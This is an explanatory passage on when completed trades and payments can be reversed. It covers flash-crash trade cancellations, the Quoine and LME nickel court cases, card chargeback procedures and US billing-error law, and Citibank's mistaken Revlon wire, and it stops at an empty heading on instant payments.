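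If the trader had paid $12.10 instead of $10, the purchase would have stood and the trader would have made $15,900. Keeping the shares would also have been safer, because the trader would then have lost only the bargain when the purchase was cancelled. The loss came from selling quickly, which normally limits a trader's risk.

The same thing can happen across two markets. A trader who bought an index fund at a very low price during the crash might have sold E-mini futures at the same time to protect against a further fall. If the exchange then cancelled the fund purchase, the futures sale would remain, and the trader would lose money as the market recovered. Traders who had hedged with options had to wait until Friday to learn which options trades the exchanges would cancel.

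During the crash, nobody could guard against this because nobody knew the threshold for cancellation. A purchase of the $30 stock at $25 was 17% below the reference price. The usual threshold of 10% to 20% put that trade at risk, but it turned out to be safe. According to *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain*, an article in the trade publication WatersTechnology, firms that help halt a falling market by buying at low prices face a good chance that an exchange or regulator will cancel those trades in the following days. A cautious firm therefore stops buying, and prices fall further.

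### Did fear of cancellation drive buyers away?

Some liquidity providers, the firms whose standing orders other people trade against, told the regulators that the risk of cancellation had concerned them before they pulled back. According to the two staffs' final report, released on 30 September 2010 and collected in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, one concern was that exchanges might cancel only some of their trades and leave them with an unintended position on one side of the market. Many participants also objected to the 60% line and complained that the process behind it was opaque.

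Nearly all of this evidence is testimony. From June to mid-August, Berman said, teams of 20 or more SEC staff interviewed market makers, high-frequency traders, brokers and fund managers for several hours each. They asked each firm how it normally traded and then what it had done that afternoon. A firm that had abandoned the market had an interest in blaming the rules, and it would benefit if they protected its trades better. But the firms did not blame every rule. SEC staff had expected to hear a lot about differences between exchanges' procedures, such as the New York pauses, but the firms mostly denied that these had stopped them from trading.

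In Berman's own summary, firms said they withdrew because prices were moving too fast, they were reaching their limits on risk, losses, position size and system capacity, and they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. The summary does not mention cancellation. Fear of cancellation was therefore one concern among several, and the interviews do not show how much it mattered. Trading records could not show this either, because they record when a firm withdrew its orders but not why. In 2010 there was also no single record of every order on every exchange and the firm behind it.

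The order of events also limits what this fear can explain. The crash began in the E-mini, where CME Group had set in advance a "no bust" range of six index points either way, within which trades would stand. Buyers disappeared there anyway, so doubts about cancellation can hardly have started the fall.

The prospect of cancellation may have deepened the later fall in share prices. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, was down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Berman found it remarkable that nobody in the entire market would spend $25 million to buy the stock at the 23% discount. He attributed this to a lack of confidence in what was happening, but buyers at that price also had reason to expect a cancellation, given the usual thresholds. Every Procter & Gamble trade stood, and anyone who bought at the low of $39.37 could have sold for more than $60 about a minute later.

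The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, whose eight members included the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the head of FINRA, endorsed this argument in its *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011). It concluded that the speed of price changes and the absence of clear stopping points had made traders uncertain, and that "lack of clarity as to the point at which trades will be broken" had made the uncertainty worse. The committee said uncertain traders either withdraw until they feel more confident or sell to get out altogether.

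The committee had read both staff reports and heard testimony at public meetings, so it relied largely on the same kind of evidence. Its conclusion is best read as expert judgment that the firms' explanation makes sense. That judgment deserves a little extra weight because one member ran an organisation that had cancelled trades under the unclear rules.

### From discretion to fixed thresholds

The rule had changed by the time the committee reported. In May, the CFTC and SEC wrote that the exchanges and FINRA were considering one fixed percentage at which they would all cancel trades. In September, the SEC approved a 30% threshold for events involving 20 or more stocks, so officials could no longer choose the cutoff after seeing the losses.

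A 30% threshold on 6 May would have cancelled about 10,000 more sales, those made at 30% to 60% below the 2:40 price. These would have included Procter & Gamble's lowest trades, since the threshold for that stock would have been about $43. The investor who sold at $12.10 would have got the shares back. For a $30 stock, the threshold would have moved to $21, and the difference in outcome between sellers just above and just below it would have shrunk to about $9 a share. Sellers in some 77,000 trades at losses of 10% to 30% would still have had no remedy.

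The change only partly helps a trader who buys in a panic. The trader no longer has to guess what officials will decide, but the threshold for cancelling a trade depends on how many stocks are eventually involved, which the trader cannot know in the first minute of a collapse. A bid of $25 for the $30 stock is 17% below the reference price. If 20 or more stocks are involved, the threshold is 30% and the purchase is safe. If only 10 are involved, the threshold is 10%, and for a single stock at that price it is 5%, so an exchange could cancel the purchase in either case.

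The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee wanted regulators to set rules before an event instead of responding afterward. It endorsed the new thresholds and two other measures. One required market makers to quote realistic prices, which effectively ended stub quotes. The other paused trading for five minutes in any of about 1,000 large stocks, and some funds, if the price moved 10% within five minutes.

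The committee recommended extending the pauses to all but the least traded stocks. It noted, however, that a pause does not prevent the trade that triggers it, and that in several cases a single mistaken trade had already halted trading in a stock for five minutes. It therefore also recommended price bands like those the exchanges introduced in 2013 as limit up-limit down.

The committee also asked the regulators to consider shortening the first market-wide halt to as little as ten minutes, allowing it as late as 3:30 p.m., and basing it on the S&P 500. It suggested a longer second pause in futures trading if the initial five-second pause did not bring buyers back. It wanted strict supervision of firms that give customers' trading programs direct access to an exchange.

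Berman had already said in October 2010 that price bands would make clearly erroneous trades much less likely. But until 2022 the bands only partly protected people who bought during a panic, because exchanges could still cancel trades made inside them. That year the exchanges gave up this power for most daytime trades.

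## What have courts said when an exchange cancelled trades and the losers sued?

Courts have looked mainly at whether the exchange's terms gave it the power to cancel. Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, reversed trades made at about 250 times the market price and lost because its terms described completed orders as irreversible. The London Metal Exchange (LME) won because its rulebook gave it a broad power to cancel, even though the traders had intended to deal at the prices they agreed. The Singapore judges also had to decide the unfamiliar question of whose knowledge counted when two programs had made the contracts late at night with no one watching.

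### Quoine's trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a platform where customers exchanged one cryptocurrency for another. It was also the platform's main dealer, with about 98% of the market-making, and it set its prices with a program that read them from other exchanges. According to the Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), staff changed some passwords on 13 April 2017 and forgot to update this program. The program could no longer get prices from the other exchanges and stopped placing orders. The alert that should have reported the fault was switched off, and nobody noticed for six days.

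Trading slowly used up the remaining orders, and by late evening on 19 April hardly any were left for exchanging bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The platform used those orders to value customers' positions, and it now calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine no longer had enough collateral. It automatically began buying ether for them with bitcoin, at whatever price was available.

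The first purchases cost about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the normal rate. When those offers ran out, the platform paid up to 1 bitcoin. At 11:52 p.m. it reached offers at 10 bitcoin from B2C2, an English trading firm. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the usual price would have been about 12. One of the two customers, a firm called Pulsar, had 13.5 bitcoin in its account. The platform did not check balances before a forced purchase, so it took more than 3,000 bitcoin from Pulsar and left the account with a large negative balance.

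The 10 bitcoin that B2C2 asked for that night was a fallback price set in advance in its trading program. Maxime Boonen, a director who had written almost all of the program, had designed it to calculate prices from the 20 best orders on the platform. It would have stopped working with too few orders, so he added the fallback, which he called a "deep price". For ether it had once been close to infinity, then about 50 bitcoin, and from June 2016 it was 10. Boonen told the court that it had to be high enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if someone accepted, but not so high that a platform would reject the order.

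At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the entries in everyone's accounts. By then, B2C2's program had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges to limit its risk. The reversal left B2C2 in much the same trouble as the flash-crash buyers who had resold their shares before the exchanges cancelled the purchases, and B2C2 sued.

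### Three attempts to find a power to cancel

Under Quoine's terms, the platform notified customers once it had filled an order, and "such an action is irreversible". In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected Quoine's argument that this bound only its customers. The court reasoned that the word "irreversible" was unqualified and that the sentences on either side of it limited Quoine's own liability, so that part of the contract plainly concerned Quoine too.

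Quoine then pointed to a risk statement it had put on its website four weeks before the trades. One sentence warned that it might cancel a transaction made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that the warning had never become part of the contract, because Quoine had uploaded the statement without telling anyone that the terms had changed, and it read like a summary of risks. Even as a contract term, they thought, the sentence would have covered only cases in which the system produced a price the customer had not intended. B2C2's program had quoted exactly the price Boonen had set, and the platform had bought at the best price available, as designed.

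The appeal judges also objected that Quoine's reading would let the platform review other people's bargains and cancel any it thought unreasonable. Officials at US stock exchanges do something fairly close to this, but they work from published percentages that traders know before they trade.

Finally, Quoine asked the court to read an unwritten power to cancel into the contract. Singapore courts do this only to fill a gap that the parties overlooked, and the clause on irreversibility left no gap. Quoine tried to introduce evidence that Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and several cryptocurrency exchanges can all cancel clearly erroneous trades. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, excluded it as irrelevant because those exchanges had written the power into their agreements and Quoine had not.

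Thorley listed a cancellation clause first among seven precautions that would probably have spared Quoine liability. The others included a working alert, a limit on the price of forced purchases and a check that customers had the money. Quoine was already considering such a clause and adopted one in September 2017, five months after the trades.

### What did the programmer know?

Quoine's other main argument was that the customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew it. If the other side merely ought to have known, a court may still set the contract aside, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably. In the leading case, an online shop advertised printers at the wrong price. The first buyer realised the offer was too good to be true and told his friends, who ordered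 printers too. The buyers could not enforce their orders.

The printer buyers knew about the mistake when they clicked, but in the Quoine case nobody on either side knew that a trade was taking place. Thorley compared the two programs to a kitchen blender, whose purpose one learns by asking the cook who filled it and turned it on. A cook has intentions while the blender is running, but Boonen had set the 10-bitcoin price ten months before anyone paid it. Thorley concluded that the court should look at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the relevant part of the program.

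Quoine proposed that the courts ask what the two sides would have agreed if they had met on a trading floor that night. Both courts rejected this as artificial, because the parties had chosen to deal through programs so that they would not have to meet.

The Court of Appeal extended the period for judging the programmer's knowledge up to the moment of the contract. Someone who writes a program innocently, later learns of a fault, and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot rely on his initial innocence. The court's test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

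On the evidence, the answer was no. Boonen knew that orders might run out, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at the fallback price. His main aims were to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something strange happened. He had not thought about customers trading with borrowed money, and he learned of Quoine's fault only afterwards. Thorley called the design opportunistic but not sinister, and admitted he found the question of Boonen's knowledge the most troubling part of the case.

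The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that has not happened yet. The appeal judges answered that he need only foresee the type of mistake. A trader might notice that a platform buys at any price when it closes customers' accounts, and set an absurd price to catch those purchases. He would fail the test even if he did not know when the next closure would come.

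But a trader who sets the same absurd price without considering who would pay it can probably keep the money. The law treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge, which closes the most blatant loophole, but the test still favours programmers who have not thought hard about how their programs might make money.

The appeal judges also rejected Thorley's view that Pulsar was mistaken about the price. They held that the price was exactly what both programs had been built to offer and accept, and that Pulsar's mistake was to assume that the platform would work properly. They relied on an English case from 1871, in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. A buyer's misjudgment of the goods does not undo a sale, even if the seller notices it, unless the quality he misjudged, here the age of the oats, was part of the bargain.

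This distinction may matter more in practice than the test of knowledge. When a program buys badly, the cause is usually an earlier fault, such as a broken data feed, an outdated price or a wrong setting. On the majority's reasoning, such errors concern the circumstances of the contract, not its terms, so they would not make it void even if the other side knew about them. The court left open whether the more flexible rules on unconscionable behaviour could cover these cases.

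### The dissent

One of the five appeal judges, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed Quoine to cancel. He agreed that the contract gave it no such power and that there was no mistake about a term in the strict sense, but he thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded if he had known what was happening that night. B2C2 itself had given the answer at 6:15 the next morning. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, adding that people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

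He would have made the trades voidable rather than void from the start, so that a court could refuse to undo them if an innocent third party had since bought the bitcoin. He also didn't think Quoine's carelessness should decide the matter, because the same trades could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable, and B2C2 would have received the same windfall.

The majority replied that the parties had agreed to trade through programs without reserving any right to review the results, so a court that allowed a review afterwards would be adding a term that neither side had asked for.

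Mance's result seems more sensible on these facts. A price 250 times too high leaves little room for dispute, and B2C2 saw at once that something had gone wrong. His test would be much harder to apply to a price that was 15% too high, where reasonable traders would disagree. Mance also said that nobody had suggested that reversal would harm B2C2 or anyone else. He noted that B2C2 had already resold part of the bitcoin, but did not consider the resale because B2C2 had not argued that it should prevent cancellation. Courts would soon have to consider such resales, since many trading programs resell or hedge what they buy within seconds.

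### B2C2 wins money but not bitcoin

B2C2 asked for its bitcoin back, but Thorley refused because the price had risen substantially since April 2017 and Quoine would have had to buy the coins at the new price. He also noted that B2C2 was a dealer whose program had begun selling the bitcoin as soon as it arrived, so the firm would not have held the coins for two years and gained from the whole increase. He held that B2C2 could have damages instead.

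In a further ruling in May 2019, the Singapore International Commercial Court held that B2C2 could not recover twice for the same wrongful reversal, although it had won on both breach of contract and breach of trust. A possible interim payment before the full assessment was still under discussion that September, when the court put B2C2's interim claim at about US$4 million.

In February 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld the judgment for breach of contract by four to one, but overturned the finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2. Quoine's database recorded how much it owed each customer, and the coins in its storage did not have to match those amounts. The judges thought this arrangement was closer to a bank deposit. A customer whose balance is only a debt has to join the other creditors if the platform fails. The court left open whether bitcoin can be held on trust at all.

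The court held that Quoine should not have cancelled the sale and gave B2C2 a right to compensation, but the cancellation was never undone.

### The London nickel trades of March 2022

The LME is the main world market for industrial metals, where customers trade contracts to buy or sell metal at a later date. The trades it cancelled did not come from a broken program. *Everyone loses as London's High Court rules for LME in nickel case* (Godell, 2023) describes how one market participant had made an enormous bet that the price of nickel would fall. Anyone with such a bet loses money when the price rises, and those who buy nickel to close their positions push the price up further.

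The price of nickel for delivery in three months rose 69% on 7 March and more than doubled in the early hours of 8 March to a record of over $100,000 a tonne, according to Freshfields' *The English Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of LME nickel crisis claims*. The LME suspended trading at 8:15 a.m. because it no longer considered the market orderly, and at 12:15 p.m. it announced that it was cancelling the day's trades. The cancelled trades were worth an estimated $12 billion, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of claims for nickel trading losses* (2024).

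The exchange cancelled the trades mainly because of the price's effect on its members. When the price moves, the exchange's clearing house, LME Clear, collects extra deposits, called margin, from members who are losing money. A member that owes 10,000 tonnes of nickel must deposit another $500 million if the price goes from $50,000 to $100,000 a tonne. The LME told the High Court that it would have had to demand close to $20 billion and that several members would have defaulted. Cancelling the trades returned the price used to calculate margin to the previous evening's level.

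The cancellation protected people who had bet on a fall at the expense of those who had sold at the high prices. Suppose a fund had bought contracts for 100 tonnes at $25,000 a tonne and sold them at $80,000 at six that morning, for a profit of $5.5 million. By lunchtime the exchange had cancelled the sale and the fund owned the contracts again. It could not sell them until the nickel market reopened on 16 March, when the price fell.

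Two firms sued. Elliott, a US hedge fund, said the cancellation cost it about $456 million in net profits, and Jane Street, a trading firm, put its loss at about $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*.

### Why the London claims failed

The LME is a private company, but it performs regulatory duties under a UK statute, so its decisions are open to judicial review. In judicial review, the court decides whether a public body had the legal power to act and used it lawfully and rationally, not whether the judges would have made the same choice. The statute also protects the exchange from damages claims over its regulatory work, except those under human rights law, as Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) notes. To win damages, the firms therefore had to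 show that the LME had violated their right to property.

The High Court dismissed both claims in November 2023. Elliott appealed, and the Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed the appeal on 7 October 2024. The rulebook allowed the LME to cancel trades when it considered this appropriate, though Elliott had argued that the exchange lacked the power to do so. The appeal judges added that the law obliged the exchange to have such a power for times when prices swing violently within hours or days, according to City AM's *Elliott's appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024). Judge Stephen Males called the price movement "a once in a generation event", Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* reports.

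Elliott's property claim failed. The court accepted that the cancelled sales had clear economic value and counted as property, according to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*. But Elliott had always owned them subject to the exchange's power to cancel, so the exchange did not infringe its rights by using that power. This leaves traders with very little protection for their property when a rulebook gives the exchange wide discretion.

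### Lawful, but was it fair?

After the High Court ruling, Jane Street said market participants should be confident that an exchange will respect trades made in good faith. It wanted exchanges to cancel trades only after "rigorous analysis and utmost consideration" (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). Elliott said the judgment raised fundamental questions for everyone who trades on UK exchanges. Godell, writing in the mining press, blamed a single oversized bet for the crisis, in which the exchange rescued itself by cancelling trades.

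The LME argued that letting the trades stand would have been worse for everyone, including the firms that sued. Hogan Lovells (2024), the law firm that represented the LME, described the exchange's actions as "entirely lawful, justified and proportionate". If several members had defaulted, some of the sellers at $80,000 might not have been paid anyway. This is a strong argument for drastic action on the morning of 8 March, but a weaker answer to the complaint about trust, because the exchange had let the price climb for hours before it stepped in.

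In March 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the LME £9.2 million for inadequate systems and controls. The relatively junior staff on duty overnight had not been properly trained to recognise a disorderly market, and they had relaxed the automatic price bands as the price rose. The fine did not make the cancellation unlawful, but it supported the view that the LME had needed to cancel trades partly because of its own poor supervision. None of the money went to the sellers.

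Soon after the crisis, the LME introduced daily limits on how far prices may move, normally 15% in either direction for its main metals, so a price can no longer double in a day. Trading in its nickel contract fell after the reopening and took more than a year to recover. It is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to distrust, since high and unstable prices also made nickel expensive to trade.

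### Two cancellations compared

Whether the trades were mistakes did not alone decide these cases. The Singapore trades stood even though they happened only because of a fault, while the London sellers lost sales they had made at prices they had chosen.

The outcomes differed mostly because Quoine had promised that trades were final and gave itself no valid exception, while every LME trader had accepted a rulebook that let the exchange cancel trades. The courts also had different roles. In Singapore the judges interpreted a private contract for themselves and gave no special weight to Quoine's view of what was reasonable. In London the judges reviewed a regulator's decision in an emergency and allowed it room for judgment. A private platform with a clause as wide as the LME's should not assume that a court would be as generous, particularly if the clause was buried in a document like Quoine's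 risk statement.

Both exchanges also had a stake in the outcome. Quoine had lent the ether and had a customer with a huge negative balance. LME Clear was the counterparty to trades that its members might have been unable to honour. Such conflicts of interest are a good reason to settle the grounds for cancellation before anyone knows who will benefit.

Under the Singapore case, a contract between programs can bind a person or firm that knows nothing about the purchase. A business that lets its program buy unsupervised should assume that a bad purchase will stand unless the marketplace's terms allow cancellation. It should check those terms before the program starts trading, because it can't rely on a court to add a right to cancel later.

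The test of the programmer's knowledge is less certain to apply to AI agents. Both courts confined their reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Thorley expected the law to develop further for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". When an AI agent decides what to charge, there may be no one who typed in the number, as Boonen did. The developer trained a general model, another company may have built a shopping service on it, and a user may only have asked for a good deal, so it is possible that none of them thought about the price.

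The Court of Appeal's approach could still help undo some agents' trades, because it counted the knowledge of whoever runs a program, as well as that of whoever wrote it, up to the moment of the contract. If an owner reads in an agent's log that it has found a shop with a broken price list, and lets it go on buying, the owner is in much the same position as the man who told his friends about the printers. The case is harder if the agent notices the error and tells nobody. Mance's question, what a reasonable trader would have thought if he had known the facts, could at least be answered there.

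The London case shows that when a rulebook gives an exchange a broad power to cancel, a program cannot treat a completed trade as certain to stand, even if the price was genuine. If the program resells or hedges immediately, its owner risks the same loss as the flash-crash buyers.

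## How do card chargebacks work, and what happens to payments that have none?

A cardholder whose purchase never arrives can usually get the money back without suing. Quoine lost in court because it had never reserved a power to cancel trades, but every bank and shop that handles card payments agrees in advance that payments can be reversed. The buyer's bank starts the reversal, and the shop must then dispute it to recover the money. Bank wires and instant transfers have no similar process. Once the money has arrived, the sender needs the recipient's consent or a court order to get it back, unless the law requires someone else to reimburse the sender. Since 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most scam victims.

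### A dispute from complaint to ruling

Suppose a customer pays a shop $500 by Visa card for a camera. The courier's records show a delivery, but the customer tells the bank that issued the card that the camera never arrived. The bank asks for details and decides whether the complaint fits one of Visa's grounds for a dispute. Visa's 2024 guide for merchants lists 23 grounds in four groups: fraud, authorisation, processing errors and consumer disputes. Non-delivery is a consumer dispute.

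The 120 days for disputing a charge usually run from the expected delivery date, but they can start on the day of purchase. In Visa's example, a customer buys a spa gift card with no expiry date on 1 November 2021 and discovers on 20 February that the spa has gone bankrupt. The last day to dispute the charge is 1 March, nine days later. A longer limit of 540 days covers some delayed deliveries, such as travel and pre-orders, according to *Stop BFCM chargebacks before they ship*, a guide from Chargeflow, which sells dispute services.

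If the complaint fits, the bank sends the transaction back through Visa to the shop's bank, the acquirer, which takes $500 out of the shop's account. The shop can accept this or contest it. It has 30 days to reply under Visa's rules and 45 under Mastercard's, according to Seamless Chex's *Visa Chargeback Rules*, another vendor's guide. The shop's best evidence here is a signed proof of delivery. If the customer had claimed a missing refund instead, the shop would send the refund's date and amount.

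The issuing bank reads the reply and may drop the case. If it doesn't, it opens pre-arbitration, which Stripe's *Chargeback arbitration* describes as a final checkpoint at which the shop can still accept the loss. Each side has 30 days for its part. After that, a bank has 10 days to ask Visa for a ruling. A case that uses every deadline takes about 100 days from the complaint to the request for a ruling. If the customer also waited the full 120 days to complain, the shop may wait more than seven months to learn whether it can keep the $500.

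Visa (2016) designed a shorter process for disputes over fraud and authorisation to remove one round of correspondence. Visa's system applies the rules automatically and assigns the loss to one side at the start. The shop can respond only on listed grounds, such as having already refunded the customer or having compelling evidence that the customer made the purchase.

### Who gains and who loses

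This example assumes that the camera cost the shop $350, that the shop pays $15 to process the sale, and that its payment company charges $20 for every dispute. Dispute fees apply "win or lose", according to ChargebackStop's *Mastercard Chargeback Guide*. The loser of an arbitration also pays Visa's ruling fee, which Chargeflow says has been $600 since April 2025. The table leaves out the banks' running costs.

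| Outcome | Customer's money | Shop | Customer's bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dispute | −$500 | +$135 | $0 |
| Shop accepts the dispute | $0 | −$385 | $0 |
| Shop contests, and the bank gives up | −$500 | +$115 | $0 |
| Shop loses in arbitration | $0 | −$985 | $0 |
| Shop wins in arbitration | −$500 | +$115 | −$600 |

After accepting one dispute, the shop has to sell three more cameras to recover the loss. The customer loses no money and, if the parcel did arrive, gets the camera for free.

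The fee determines when a sensible shop will stop contesting a chargeback. When the case reaches arbitration, the shop can concede and lose $385, or continue and either make $115 or lose $985. Continuing is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above about 55%. For a $60 purchase, the threshold is 91%, so a shop with good but imperfect evidence should give up. The right to a ruling is therefore worth little in small disputes, as both sides know.

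### What the law guarantees

Most of this procedure is set by private contract. Visa and Mastercard write the rules, and banks and shops must accept them to take part. The networks can change those rules, and a customer generally can't sue to enforce them. The law also provides a narrower set of rights that the networks cannot remove.

For credit cards in the United States, these rights come mainly from the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, whose central section is *Correction of billing errors* in the U.S. Code. Billing errors include charges the customer did not make, wrong amounts, and goods that did not arrive as agreed. A customer must write to the bank within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the charge. The bank has 30 days to acknowledge the letter. Within two billing cycles, and never more than 90 days, it must either correct the account or explain in writing why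 the charge was right. A bank that breaks these rules forfeits its claim to the disputed sum, but only up to $50, which is a weak penalty when the dispute is over $500.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, sets out the detailed rules in Regulation Z. Late deliveries, wrong quantities and deliveries to the wrong address all count as billing errors, according to the CFPB's *Billing error resolution*, but the poor quality of goods the customer accepted does not. The customer does not have to contact the shop first. While the bank investigates, the customer may withhold the disputed sum, and the bank may not report it as overdue. Someone who disputes a $2 item on a $300 bill and pays the other $298 on time keeps the interest-free period on the rest.

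A separate provision lets customers refuse to pay the bank for defective goods if they could have refused to pay the shop. It covers only purchases over $50 made in the customer's home state or within 100 miles of home, and only the part of the bill that is still unpaid. The customer must first try to settle with the shop.

Debit cards come under a different statute, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, and its Regulation E. The difference matters because a debit payment has already left the customer's account. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) explains that the customer can complain by telephone and the bank has 10 business days to investigate. The bank can take 45 days, or 90 for a purchase in a shop, if it credits the customer's account in the meantime. When a customer says that somebody else made the payment, the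 bank has to prove that the customer authorised it. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of noticing loses at most $50. Someone who waits longer can lose up to $500, and more if the theft appears on a statement and goes unreported for 60 days. For credit cards the limit is always $50.

Regulation E does not give customers a claim for goods that never arrive. *Disputed Territory* (2020), by the credit union trade association NAFCU, calls the credit-card rule unique in this respect. A customer who bought the camera with a debit card therefore relies entirely on the network's rules.

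| | Credit-card law | Debit-card law | Network rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else used the card | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goods never arrived | Yes | No | Yes |
| Customer accepted goods that proved defective | Sometimes, under the separate provision | No | Yes |
| Usual time to complain | 60 days from the statement | 60 days from the statement | 120 days |

The law and the network rules can also lead to different outcomes for the same complaint. Under the statute, a bank can reject a claim of non-delivery once it establishes that the shop delivered, mailed or otherwise sent the goods. If the shop posted the camera and a thief took it from the doorstep, the shop may have satisfied the law. But Visa allows a dispute when the customer did not receive the goods, so the shop could still lose.

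The two timetables don't match either. The CFPB's commentary forbids a bank to take back a credit after the legal period, which lasts at most 90 days, even if the bank later finds evidence that the customer was wrong. But a dispute can reach arbitration after 100 days. A bank that credited the $500 and then loses in arbitration can end up paying $1,100 for the camera and the fee, which is one reason for banks to settle early.

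### Fraud, non-delivery and regret

A payment is fraudulent when someone made it without the cardholder's authority. For purchases in person, who bears the loss often depends on whose equipment was out of date, so a shop that can't read chip cards may bear the loss from a counterfeit one. For online purchases, the shop usually bears the loss. But if the shop used a service such as Visa Secure, which asks the customer's bank to confirm the buyer's identity, and the bank did so, the bank generally bears it.

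In a non-delivery case, the cardholder approved the payment but the seller failed to deliver. When a buyer regrets a purchase, both sides have done what they promised. Neither the law nor the card networks treat regret as grounds for a chargeback, so the buyer depends on the shop's returns policy. A shop that hid its policy or refuses to follow it can still lose a dispute.

The bank sees only a charge and the customer's complaint, so someone who regrets a purchase can get the money back by saying "I never bought this" or "it never came". The industry calls this friendly fraud or first-party fraud. Many such disputes are honest mistakes by customers who don't recognise the company name on a statement, forget that a subscription renews each year, or don't know that a child has used the card. Other customers are trying to keep the goods and get their money back.

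The procedure makes it easy to file false claims. The customer pays no fee, doesn't have to speak to the shop, and rarely faces a penalty for being wrong. The bank wants to keep its customer, and the CFPB's commentary allows it to correct an alleged error without investigating. The shop has the most to lose and the best records, but it can't see the customer's account or know what the customer told the bank.

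Since 2023, Visa has let shops defend some fraud disputes with the customer's purchase history. A shop can point to two earlier payments on the same card that nobody disputed, both at least 120 days old, and show that they came from the same device or internet address as the disputed one. This is persuasive evidence against a regular customer who denies making a purchase, but it doesn't help with a first-time buyer or with a regular who admits the purchase and says the parcel never came.

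### How many disputes there are, and who counts them

Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. It published this figure in April 2026 when introducing six products for handling disputes, so it had a commercial reason to stress the growth. Visa's reported transactions grew faster, from about 138 billion in its 2019 financial year to 257.5 billion in its 2025 one. The share of payments that customers dispute therefore fell, to roughly one in 2,400 in 2025.

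Visa also says that inefficient disputes cost billions of dollars a year, but doesn't explain how it reached that figure. Card networks penalise shops that have too many disputes. According to Seamless Chex, Visa's threshold in the US, Canada and Europe has been 1.5% of transactions since April 2026, with a minimum of 1,500 cases a month. Disputes that a shop wins usually still count toward the total, except those it defends using the customer's history. A shop close to the limit may therefore refund a customer it believes is lying.

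How often shops win is much harder to establish. The available figures come mostly from companies that contest disputes for a fee, and are based on surveys or those companies' own clients. The denominator also varies. If a shop receives 100 disputes, contests 50 and wins 20, it has won 40% of the disputes it contested but recovered the money in only 20% of all disputes. Companies selling representation prefer the first figure, while those selling prevention prefer the second. Neither figure indicates how many of the customers were honest, because shops choose to contest the cases in which their evidence is strongest.

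### Wires, and Citibank's $900 million mistake

No network handles disputes over wire transfers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every state has adopted, governs large transfers between banks in the United States. Once the recipient's bank has accepted a payment, the sender's bank can cancel it only if the recipient's bank agrees, and only for a few reasons, such as a duplicate payment, the wrong recipient or an excessive amount. Otherwise the sender has to sue the recipient under the general law on mistaken payments.

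Citibank had to do this in 2020. It handled payments on a loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, and on 11 August it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Staff had to tick three boxes in the payment software to keep the principal inside the bank, but they ticked only one. Three people approved the transaction. Citibank sent the lenders nearly $900 million of its own money, which almost exactly paid off a loan not due until 2023.

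Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million, relying on a New York rule that the state's highest court had applied to wires in 1991 in *Banque Worms v. BankAmerica*. The rule lets a creditor keep money it is owed, even if the payer sent it by mistake, as long as the creditor did not know of the mistake and did nothing to cause it. The reasoning resembles Mansfield's on the stolen banknote, in that a company paid what it is owed should be able to spend the money without investigating why it came.

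In February 2021 Judge Jesse Furman ruled for the lenders. The payments matched the debt to the cent, and Furman found it reasonable for the lenders to believe that a bank as sophisticated as Citibank had meant to send them. Traders at one of the lenders joked about the error in messages, but only after Citibank announced it.

A federal appeals court overturned the ruling on 8 September 2022 because the rule protects a creditor only if the debt is already due, and Revlon's debt was not due for another three years when Citibank paid it. The court also found that the lenders had ample warning that the payment might be a mistake. Revlon was in serious financial trouble, its loan was trading at well under half its face value, and nobody had sent the notice that the contract required before an early repayment. A careful investor would have telephoned to ask about the payment. Revlon was bankrupt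 by the time of the appeal ruling, so Citibank could hardly have recovered the money from the company.

Two years after receiving the money, the lenders then returned it through new payments, because no one had the power to reverse the wires. The appeals court narrowed the circumstances in which a recipient can keep a mistaken payment but left the basic protection in place. If Citibank had mistakenly paid off a loan on its due date, and nothing had looked odd, the lenders could probably have kept the money.

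### Instant payments

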